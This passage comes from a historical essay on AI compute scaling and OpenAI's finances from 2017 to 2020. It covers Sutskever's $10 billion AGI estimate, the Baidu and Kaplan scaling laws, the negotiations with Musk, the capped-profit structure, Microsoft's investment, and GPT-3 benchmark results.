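The Dota team also got less from extra chips than Facebook had. In small tests early in training, Berner and colleagues found that training with a batch eight times larger reached a given level of skill only about 2.5 times faster, so it used about three times as much compute. They suspected that larger batches would give a better speedup later in training.

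### The estimate of July 2017

Sutskever made his estimate before most of these results. He emailed Musk and Brockman on 12 July 2017, four days after the first narrow win over the semi-professional, with the subject "The business of building AGI". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

He had almost reversed his 2016 view. He now wrote that if computers were too slow, "no amount of cleverness" would produce AGI, and that slow computers might explain all past failures. He argued that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments and use a bigger model if an experiment finishes sooner. Faster hardware therefore widens the range of discoveries they can make in that time.

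Sutskever still thought several key ideas were missing. Nobody knew how to build a system that was curious, that used one skill to learn another, or that coped with situations unlike those in its training. But he expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware to test them. Legg had made a similar argument in 2009.

Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. OpenAI could pay for that with donations, which eventually came to $137 million. It would still have only a twentieth as many GPUs as Google's main AI research group, which by his estimate had about 100,000. Later years would be harder to pay for, because spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially. He had "reason to believe" that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware,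 but that upper limit was more than 70 times what donors gave.

The published email contains no calculation behind the $10 billion, and it is unclear whether the figure covers one machine or everything bought along the way. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) recalled that its leaders understood in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. The July email supports a smaller claim of under $10 billion in total, starting with $12 million. Both can be true only if most of the spending came in the final few years. Either figure was far above the $100 million that Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise, and within days they and Musk were discussing a for-profit company.

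The $10 billion estimate now looks much too low. According to *AI scaling*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, Anthropic spent nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that money went to serving customers, so the total is not the cost of building one system. But a lab with $10 billion for its whole existence could not match Anthropic's spending for more than a few months.

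The estimate may have been low partly because Sutskever overestimated how fast hardware would improve, the same kind of mistake Moravec had made in 1976. Sutskever thought hardware for neural networks would get ten times faster every year for four or five years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that since 2023 the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by 49% a year. Over five years, tenfold annual growth would multiply performance by 100,000, while 49% growth would multiply it by about 7. The two figures cover different years, and one measures speed while the other measures performance per dollar, but these differences can't explain such a large gap. When chips improve more slowly than a lab expects, it has to buy more of them.

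Some of his other forecasts also failed. He expected that within three years robotics would be completely solved, and that AI would prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions. Robotics was nowhere near solved by 2020, and the other two took until the mid-2020s. The 7-to-10-day rule did not last either, since OpenAI Five trained for 180 days. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020.

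Sutskever was most wrong about how labs would pursue AGI. He thought that within as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use enough compute to produce it, given the right algorithm. He expected researchers to find that algorithm after another two to four years of experiments in a simulation where programs compete with each other, much like Dota. The email mentions language only to predict convincing chatbots. He was right that leading labs would need far more hardware, but he expected to use it on a different kind of system from the language models that later used most of it.

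### Independent evidence from Baidu

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese company Baidu measured the returns to scale for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They trained networks on a small part of each dataset, then repeatedly increased the amount of data, roughly doubling it each time. For each amount, they searched for the network size that gave the lowest error. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

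In all four areas the error followed a power law:

error ≈ b / nᵅ

As in the Bell Labs formula of 1993, n is the number of training examples. The Baidu team expected a minimum error that no amount of data can remove, but their experiments had not reached it. Earlier theory mostly predicted an exponent α of 0.5 or 1, but the team found much smaller values. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents, assuming that the power law continues that far.

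| Task | Exponent α | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | 0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | 10 times as much |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | 220 times as much |
| Predicting the next character of a text | 0.094 | 1,600 times as much |
| Predicting the next word of a text | 0.066 | 36,000 times as much |

Better network designs lowered error at every amount of data but did not change the exponent. Hestness and colleagues concluded that new designs depend on "unreliable epiphany", while more data and compute bring predictable gains. This challenged the idea that progress comes mainly from clever people.

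The best network size also grew with the amount of data, though more slowly. For predicting words, the number of parameters rose roughly as the amount of data to the power 0.69. To cut the loss by 10%, a lab would need about 5 times the data and 3 times the parameters, and so about 15 times the compute. The Baidu team was itself short of compute. Its largest networks often did not fit in a GPU's memory, and its longest runs took six weeks.

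These results came out too late to have influenced the July email, and the two groups had reached similar conclusions separately. But the Baidu results did not suggest that language was the best place to spend money. Word prediction had the flattest curve, and Hestness and colleagues warned that language models would need significantly more data to improve much. OpenAI published its own scaling laws for language models in 2020.

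### How fast training compute was growing

In 2018 Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Danny Hernandez measured the trend across the field in *AI and Compute*, an analysis for OpenAI that estimated the training compute of well-known systems since AlexNet. Where they could, they counted the arithmetic operations in the network and multiplied by the number of training examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of GPUs by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that each GPU ran at a third of its top speed. They aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

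OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" found a 300,000-fold increase in training compute between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. Compute had doubled about 18 times in just over five years, or once every 3.4 months. Better chips explained part of the increase, but it happened mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Before 2012, the compute in notable systems had doubled about every two years.

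The analysis also shows that Sutskever had exaggerated how sudden the change was. Some results between 2014 and 2016 already used 10 to 100 GPUs, although adding more quickly became less useful. Some of the most useful research still needed little compute. In June 2017, the month of Sutskever's first email, Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. OpenAI estimated that training the Transformer took 0.089 petaflop-days, about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet. OpenAI Five took more than 8,000 times as much as the Transformer.

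Amodei and Hernandez believed that the largest training runs used hardware worth several million dollars. They noted that the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so the limit on spending was still far away, though a nonprofit would reach its own limit much sooner. If compute grew tenfold a year and chips didn't get cheaper, a $5 million cluster would become a $5 billion one in three years.

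Growth in compute slowed down. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems and reports that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. For the largest models, from late 2015 on, it doubled about every ten months. Over five years, compute grows about 200,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months, about 1,000-fold if it doubles every six months, and 64-fold if it doubles every ten months.

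Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months for the same years, so Amodei and Hernandez had not simply miscounted. Their preferred explanation is that big companies made a one-time jump in spending around 2015 and 2016, with projects like AlphaGo, and that the OpenAI analysis treated this jump as part of the ordinary trend. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. Sevilla and colleagues admit that they relied partly on judgement to separate large models from ordinary ones.

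The latest figures fall between the estimates of 2018 and 2022. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. It estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 7,500 times as much as OpenAI Five. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), larger clusters have probably been the main source of growth since 2018, which fits what Sutskever wrote about combining chips.

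Because chips are improving, the price of training rises more slowly than compute, by a factor of about 3.5 a year. If a lab started with the $12 million Sutskever requested in 2017 and its spending grew at that rate, it would be spending $6.3 billion a year after five years.

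## How OpenAI went from nonprofit to capped-profit company, 2017 to 2019

Based on Sutskever's July 2017 estimate, OpenAI's leaders aimed to raise about $10 billion. Over the next twenty months they considered a merger with a chip company, a government project, a company under Musk, much larger donations, joining Musk's car company Tesla, and a sale of digital tokens. In March 2019 they settled on a company that limits how much its investors can earn.

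Most of the evidence comes from emails, messages and private notes that became public after Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI selected many of these documents, and redacted parts of them, for blog posts defending its side of the case. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* marks which documents OpenAI released and which come from court exhibits. Some of those less convenient for OpenAI appear only in the exhibits. Musk's lawyers also quoted selectively from the private notes of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer.

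### A chip company and a government project

On 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever sent his estimate, Brockman met Musk and raised the idea of merging with Cerebras, a startup designing chips for neural networks. The merger would have given OpenAI hardware rather than money. Sutskever thought the Cerebras design, if real, was far ahead of Google's chips, and that exclusive access to it would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors.

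The conversation moved on to OpenAI's legal structure. According to Brockman's summary, Musk said that a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later, Sutskever's list of next steps included designing a for-profit structure and negotiating merger terms with Cerebras.

It is unclear who would have controlled the merged company. By September, Brockman and Sutskever expected any purchase of Cerebras to go through Tesla, and they objected that Tesla had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns. The released emails don't show why the idea went no further, but the talks with Musk collapsed that month. By March 2018, OpenAI was only waiting to test a Cerebras chip, which was due in August.

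The government project got even less far. On 21 July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Brockman replied with a three-step path: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and then a government project, which he dated "when: ??". A government could have supplied billions of dollars and would presumably have wanted control. None of the released emails develops the idea.

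### A company under Musk

On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's program beat a former world champion at one-on-one Dota, and that night Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. He, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever then spent about six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company. They had in mind a public benefit corporation, which their notes call a "b-corp". Musk registered one through his wealth manager in September, as ABC News reports in *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

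The company would have begun with a round of investment, mostly from Musk. Brockman and Sutskever wanted $200 million to $1 billion, because they thought the data centre alone would cost $100 million. In return, Musk wanted to be CEO, appoint four of the first seven directors and own most of the company. A message between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, describes him as "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50–60% of the equity.

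Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. He wanted the board to grow to 12 or perhaps 16 people, and at 16 his four seats would carry 25% of the votes. But he also proposed that a new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block a candidate. His four appointees could therefore have kept the board from growing beyond seven, and his majority might have lasted as long as he wanted.

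Brockman and Sutskever had asked in August for an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk told Zilis that this was "very annoying" and that they should go and start their own company, but the talks continued. On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He wrote that the two of them were willing to give up equity and make themselves easy to fire, but that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want that control, but they doubted him because he had insisted on being CEO, so that everyone would know who was in charge, while also saying that he hated being a CEO.

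In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever also told Altman that they didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their own decisions, and that this was why they hadn't pushed harder on control. The founders wanted a company partly to pay for computers and, by their own account, partly for the equity they would get.

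Musk replied nine minutes later that the discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the two had made a firm commitment to stay. The next morning, Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

Nobody in the exchange doubted that the company could raise money, so the plan failed over control. Later accounts make Musk's terms look worse, but they come from people he was suing. OpenAI has written that he wanted majority equity to help accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. Altman recalled Musk suggesting that he might pass control to his children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

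### What donors could have paid for

Two days after the talks collapsed, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would like to continue with the nonprofit. That would have left its board in control and made OpenAI dependent on donations. Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars with a serious effort, but Altman saw a definite way to raise only tens of millions.

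One donor might have given much more to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, an OpenAI director, ran Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Zilis reported in an email that the plan for a for-profit had irked Karnofsky and that he had "potentially offered" more money if OpenAI dropped it, though he had not firmly committed. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* drew attention to the email, which was in the court exhibits but not in OpenAI's own posts.

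In notes from 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He also recorded Musk's complaint of having supplied 70% of the cash so far. OpenAI puts Musk's total donations at less than $45 million, so if the 70% was right, OpenAI had received at most about $64 million in cash by then, less than half of what it might need for 2018 alone. Karnofsky's $100 million and some smaller gifts could have covered the year, but not a $10 billion programme. Musk predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw that number.

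OpenAI raised money as a nonprofit over the winter, and it says Musk congratulated it on a successful round in mid-January 2018. So donors could probably have supported a lab of OpenAI's existing size, but they could not have paid for the growth its leaders thought necessary.

Musk's court filings give a less sympathetic account of that autumn, alleging that his co-founders "secretly had other plans". The filings quote Brockman's notes from 6 November, in which he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" and that turning OpenAI into one without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Brockman also wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they switched to a b-corp three months later "it was a lie". In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, Musk's lawyer calls what OpenAI's leaders told Musk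 about its charitable mission "knowingly false assurances".

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) responds with longer extracts, which help its case in one respect. Musk says in his filing that he insisted OpenAI remain an essentially "philanthropic endeavor", but according to the notes of that call, he asked how to turn the nonprofit into a philanthropic company, a "B-corp or C-corp or something", while keeping the nonprofit "in some form". The extracts also include Brockman's admission that "the true answer is that we want him out". OpenAI replies that nobody lied to Musk, and that the pair never accepted his terms for committing to the nonprofit, which included two more board seats for him and a promise not to quit for some time.

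The courts did not fully settle who was right. In 2025 the judge wrote that whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. But both sides agree that the founders had become concerned in 2017 that AGI would require more money than a nonprofit could raise from donors. Musk's own filing says so, which is stronger evidence than OpenAI's word alone because he had little reason to concede it.

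### Tesla, tokens and Musk's departure

A few weeks after the talks broke down, Musk told the others that a separate for-profit could never have raised enough money. He now wanted OpenAI to join Tesla. According to OpenAI's later account, this would have given it a budget of $1 billion immediately, which would then have grown exponentially.

Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead Tesla's AI work, argued for funding OpenAI through Tesla in an email on 31 January 2018. He put DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 at about $250 million, excluding computing, and guessed that they had since reached $500 million a year. Google's parent company had earned about $20 billion in 2016, so even the higher figure was only 2.5% of its profits. Karpathy expected a for-profit OpenAI to attract plenty of investment, but he worried that building a product would distract it from research and that investors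 might push it in the wrong direction. Tesla already had a product, and he thought that if OpenAI helped it develop self-driving cars within two or three years, the extra sales could pay for AI research.

Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever and called it "exactly right". But Musk ran Tesla, so joining it would have put OpenAI under his control, as well as under Tesla's duty to its shareholders. This would have recreated the problem Brockman and Sutskever had objected to in September. OpenAI's staff also did not want to work at Tesla. In his November notes, Brockman had ranked the options he and Sutskever would accept: a PBC with a suitable control structure, then a well-funded nonprofit, then quitting to start something of their own. He added that they preferred the nonprofit to Tesla.

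In January they also considered an initial coin offering (ICO), a sale of digital tokens to the public. They hoped to raise the full $10 billion this way through a for-profit subsidiary. Zilis described the tokens as something like an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so buyers would apparently have received a claim on future computing. Token buyers usually get no vote, so OpenAI would have kept control, though the terms aren't in the released emails. OpenAI writes that Musk supported the plan at first and said it solved the long-term funding problem. On 21 January Altman told him that members of the safety team had many concerns about it. By 31 January Musk opposed it too, because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and Brockman replied that his thinking had moved the same way.

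Brockman also wrote in his reply that he and Sutskever had found they could convince reputable potential funders that AGI might arrive within ten years. He said these people had some "appetite for donations" but a "very large appetite for investments".

Brockman's email is the most direct evidence that the nonprofit form was limiting what OpenAI could raise, because it compares what the same people would donate with what they would invest. He wrote it privately, more than a year before OpenAI had to justify the change in public. But he gave no amounts, and he was trying to persuade Musk that OpenAI could still succeed. He also wasn't entirely candid, since he wrote that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit" less than three months after his notes recorded that he and Sutskever wanted a public benefit corporation. In the same email, he wrote that OpenAI was losing people almost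 entirely over pay.

Musk left the board on 20 February 2018. OpenAI said publicly that Tesla's growing interest in AI gave him a conflict of interest (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). That was true, since he planned to pursue advanced AI at Tesla, but it left out the failed negotiations. According to OpenAI, Musk told the staff as he left to follow whatever path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year. That December he wrote to OpenAI's leaders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

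### The terms of OpenAI LP

By late March 2018 Altman was working on the capped-return structure that OpenAI eventually adopted. Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies might invest even if OpenAI capped their return at 50 times what they put in, apparently because they wanted access to its technology. In April Altman expected to start raising the first round within four to six weeks, but it took him most of a year. In December 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI still had enough money for about two more years, even with aggressive growth.

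OpenAI announced a new company, a limited partnership called OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners put in money or work and share the profits but do not manage it. The nonprofit controlled the general partner, and investors and employees became limited partners. Their claims were on the company, so the ban on the nonprofit distributing profits did not apply.

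Control stayed with the nonprofit's board. Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, investors could not vote out its directors. Three of the board's eight members, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for OpenAI.

The company's main legal duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. The Charter committed OpenAI to use AGI for everyone's benefit. If a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came before their financial interests, even if that meant losing their whole stake. Altman wrote to Musk that all the investors understood "they should never expect a profit". In practice, the board decided what the Charter required, so enforcement depended on the board.

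OpenAI also limited the directors' financial interests. Only a minority could hold stakes in the company at one time, which on a board of eight meant at most three. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including whether to pay investors and employees. The rule did not cover salaries, so a director who worked for OpenAI but held no equity could still vote on matters that affected its finances. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how the rule applied to Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who sat on the board while his charitable foundation was one of the investors.

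OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It negotiated each partner's cap in advance and expected to set lower caps in later rounds, as the risk fell. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Employees also received capped stakes, which let OpenAI offer recruits something like the equity they could get at a startup.

OpenAI added that it might update these arrangements "as the world changes". It committed to its mission but did not promise to keep any particular cap.

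### When the cap takes effect

TechCrunch gave an example on the day of the announcement. An investor who puts in $10 million can receive at most $1 billion (100 × $10 million). If their share of the profits would otherwise have been $1.5 billion, the nonprofit gets the $500 million above the cap.

The company has to become extremely valuable before that happens. According to the research firm Sacra, the first investors bought in at a valuation of $1 billion, so $10 million would have bought about 1% of the company. The table assumes that this investor keeps the 1% and that everyone receives profits in proportion to their stakes until they reach the cap.

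| Profits owed to all stakeholders | 1% share without a cap | Paid to the investor | Paid to the nonprofit from this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $150 billion | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion |

The cap does not affect this investor until OpenAI has produced $100 billion in profits for its stakeholders. If later funding rounds reduced the stake to half a percent, the threshold would rise to $200 billion. An investor who reached the cap in exactly ten years would have earned about 58% a year. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, compared a 100-fold return to investing early in a really good startup, though not one of the most successful. Most startups return far less, so a 100-fold cap would make no difference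 to their investors.

OpenAI justified the number by saying that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. If that was right, most of the money would go to the nonprofit, as in the last row of the table. But if OpenAI became merely a very successful software company, its first investors might keep as much as ordinary shareholders would have.

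A high cap also lets investors back a project that is unlikely to succeed. If they lose everything when the project fails, a cap of 100 times their investment lets them break even on average with a 1% chance of reaching it. A cap of 20 times requires a 5% chance, and a cap of 10 times requires a 10% chance. TechCrunch argued that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have achieved many of the same goals, but that depends on how likely investors thought success was. Altman's talks in 2018 suggest that some companies would have accepted a cap of 50 times, but they also wanted access to the technology.

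### Microsoft's first billion

The first round came mainly from Hoffman's foundation and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. Sacra puts Khosla's investment at $50 million, which could return up to $5 billion under the cap. Before announcing the round, Altman told Musk that OpenAI was already discussing a "multi-billion dollar investment" with someone else.

On 22 July 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion, more than seven times the cash that donors ever gave OpenAI. Vanian (2019) reports in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* that Altman said the investment was cash, not credits for Microsoft's cloud service. But Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so some of the money would probably return to Microsoft as payment for computing. The companies also agreed to develop new supercomputers together.

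Besides gaining OpenAI as a customer, Microsoft received a stake in the for-profit company that Brockman described to Kahn as "significant but not majority." It also had the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not yet used it. OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's profit cap, but even a cap of 20 times its $1 billion investment, far below the first investors' limit, would have allowed it to receive $20 billion.

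Microsoft also became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of AGI. This was a change from March, when OpenAI had written that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. A draft of that announcement, which Altman sent to Musk, had said that OpenAI was open to "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing", but OpenAI cut the phrase before publication. In July it explained that building its own product would cover its costs but change its focus. Karpathy had raised that change of focus as one of his objections to a for-profit OpenAI, and licensing the technology avoided it by leaving Microsoft to build the products.

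### Criticism and replies in 2019

Many critics thought OpenAI had abandoned its founding promise to work free of financial obligations. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) mocked it for switching sectors "willy-nilly". Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, told Kahn that anyone who had believed Musk and Altman were building a nonprofit for the good of mankind had been fooling themselves. He called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project".

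Sutskever replied on Reddit that OpenAI had no way to stay at the cutting edge of AI research without "massively increasing our compute investment". This answers the charge that OpenAI didn't need investors, but it doesn't explain why they should be able to earn 100 times their money, or why OpenAI had to stay at the cutting edge. OpenAI gave a reason for staying at the cutting edge in its Charter. It believed that safety and policy work alone would not be enough to influence how AGI affected the world.

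Critics also asked what would stop OpenAI from becoming an ordinary company. Irpan, writing the day after the announcement, reported their worry that the cap on returns might later rise from 100 times the investment to 1,000, or that directors with financial stakes might come to dominate the board. Only the board and the contracts could prevent such changes, and OpenAI removed the cap in 2025. Asked about the Microsoft deal, Brockman replied that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission. That was a formal protection, but it would become harder to use as OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft for money and computing.

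Irpan thought the two sides were arguing past each other. If AGI might arrive soon and would take a lot of computing, everything OpenAI was doing made sense. The critics understood this argument but didn't think OpenAI believed it, and suspected that talk of AGI was a way to stay solvent. Emails released since suggest the critics were wrong about this. Sutskever and Brockman said much the same things about AGI and computing in private in 2017, when they had no critics to answer. But the emails also show them thinking about their own equity and arguing over who would be in charge, and OpenAI mentioned neither when it announced the new company.

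Microsoft's $1 billion investment was not meant to last, and it was only a tenth of Sutskever's $10 billion figure. In October 2019, Altman said that OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". For comparison, Vanian noted that the charity United Way raises $4.6 billion a year.

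## The scaling laws of 2020 to 2022 and what they let labs plan

OpenAI began turning from games to language before Microsoft invested. In February 2019 it presented GPT-2, a Transformer with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next token in 40 gigabytes of web text. GPT-2 had not been trained for anything else, but it showed traces of other skills. For example, it could translate a little French, even though its developers had tried to filter out every language except English and only 10 megabytes of French got past the filter. It was still far from useful. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that GPT-2 scored only 4% on a standard test of factual questions.

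On 13 March 2019, two days after OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge, and "by a large margin". One of his examples was the chess program that defeated the world champion in 1997 using massive search, the kind of search McCarthy had seen as a sign of ignorance. Its success dismayed most computer chess researchers, who had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game.

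Sutton thought researchers kept making this mistake because they treated their computing power as constant. That is nearly true over a single project, where adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes so much cheaper that general methods overtake those built on human knowledge. Like Moravec and Legg, he was relying on falling prices. A lab could use his lesson to choose which methods to back, but not to work out how much to spend or what it would get for the money.

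### What Kaplan and colleagues measured

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, nearly all of them at OpenAI, published results from training Transformers of many sizes to predict text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The smallest network had 768 parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion, about as many as GPT-2. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

The Baidu team had found in 2017 that error falls along a power law as data grows. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of a language model follows a power law in each of three inputs:

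loss ≈ (k / x)ᵅ

Here x is the number of parameters or tokens, or the amount of compute, and k and α are constants the researchers estimated separately for each input. The formula holds for one input only if the others aren't limiting the model's performance. For compute, it assumes that the lab splits the compute optimally between a larger model and more text. The last two columns of the table follow from the exponents.

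| Input | Exponent α | Cut in loss from doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 9,000 times |
| Tokens | 0.095 | 6% | 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | 1 million times |

Using ten times the compute divides the loss by 10 to the power 0.05, or about 1.12, which lowers it by about 11%. If a $1 million training run reaches a loss of 3.0, a $10 million run would reach 2.67 and a $100 million run 2.38. Each step costs ten times as much as the last and brings a slightly smaller gain, but the lab knows roughly what loss to expect.

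The details of the design mattered much less than size. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss when the number of parameters stayed fixed. This was true only among Transformers. An older kind of network, the LSTM, predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did but predicted later tokens less well.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. The best number of parameters rose as compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a lab should therefore make its model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. Model size should grow faster than data even though the table gives data the larger exponent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model learns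 more from each token, so it needs fewer of them to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

They noticed that if the amount of training text grew as slowly as they advised, the compute formula would eventually predict a lower loss than the data formula allowed. They estimated that the two formulas would begin to contradict each other at about 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance there. In hindsight, the contradiction was also a hint that their recipe used too little text.

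### Why an 11% cut in loss could matter

A lower loss has no commercial value in itself, and Kaplan and colleagues said it remained to be seen whether it would make models better at useful tasks. They suspected that smooth progress on average could hide abrupt changes in ability, much as steady economic growth doesn't show which technologies produced it.

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy. A model gets most of its early improvement from learning spelling, common words and grammar. In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen gives an example of what a model learns later. If a sentence says that Janelle ate some ice cream because "he" likes sweet things, any reader sees the mistake. Yet a model that always picked the right pronoun would have only a slightly lower loss than one that guessed.

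A gain in understanding can lower a model's average loss only slightly. Suppose one token in a hundred is a choice between two words that depends on understanding the passage. A model that guesses gives the right word a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 on that token. If it learns to choose correctly, that loss falls almost to zero, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.007, or 0.3% for a model with a loss of 2.4. An 11% cut is nearly 40 times as large, so it could reflect a lot of new understanding.

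A model can also lower its loss in less valuable ways, such as memorising facts or picking up quirks of the websites in its training text, and the formula counts these gains the same as any others. A lab had to train a much larger model and try it on real tasks to find out which kind of gain it was getting.

### GPT-3 as the test

OpenAI published the results for GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest comparable one, and trained on 300 billion tokens. Training took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop-days, on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

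Brown and colleagues write that Jared Kaplan's analysis of scaling laws led them to train much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. Their paper credits Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving. OpenAI trained eight versions, starting from 125 million parameters, to see how performance changed with size. The power law held for another hundredfold increase in compute, with only small deviations from the curve.

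The larger surprise was that GPT-3 could often do a task correctly from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Developers normally adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of examples. With GPT-3, a user could instead put between ten and a hundred examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, followed by a new case for the model to complete. OpenAI called this few-shot learning. According to the AI Index (2021), an annual report on the field, GPT-2 had mostly lacked this ability.

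| Test | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2% | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| Likely ending of a story (HellaSwag) | 78.9% | 79.3% | 85.6% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 14.6% | 29.9% | 44.5% |

The LAMBADA result in the first row settled a small dispute. Shortly before, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had noted that doubling the size of a language model raised the best score on LAMBADA by only 1.5 percentage points, and argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues responded by reporting a gain of more than 18 points. Part of this gain came from the examples in the prompt, which showed the model that the answer had to be a single word, but even without them the gain was 8 points.

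GPT-3 did poorly on other tests. It was hardly better than guessing at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. A bug had also left some test questions in the training text, despite OpenAI's attempt to remove them, and the model was too expensive to retrain. Brown and colleagues compared scores on contaminated and clean questions and found little difference on most tests.

### What people concluded from GPT-3

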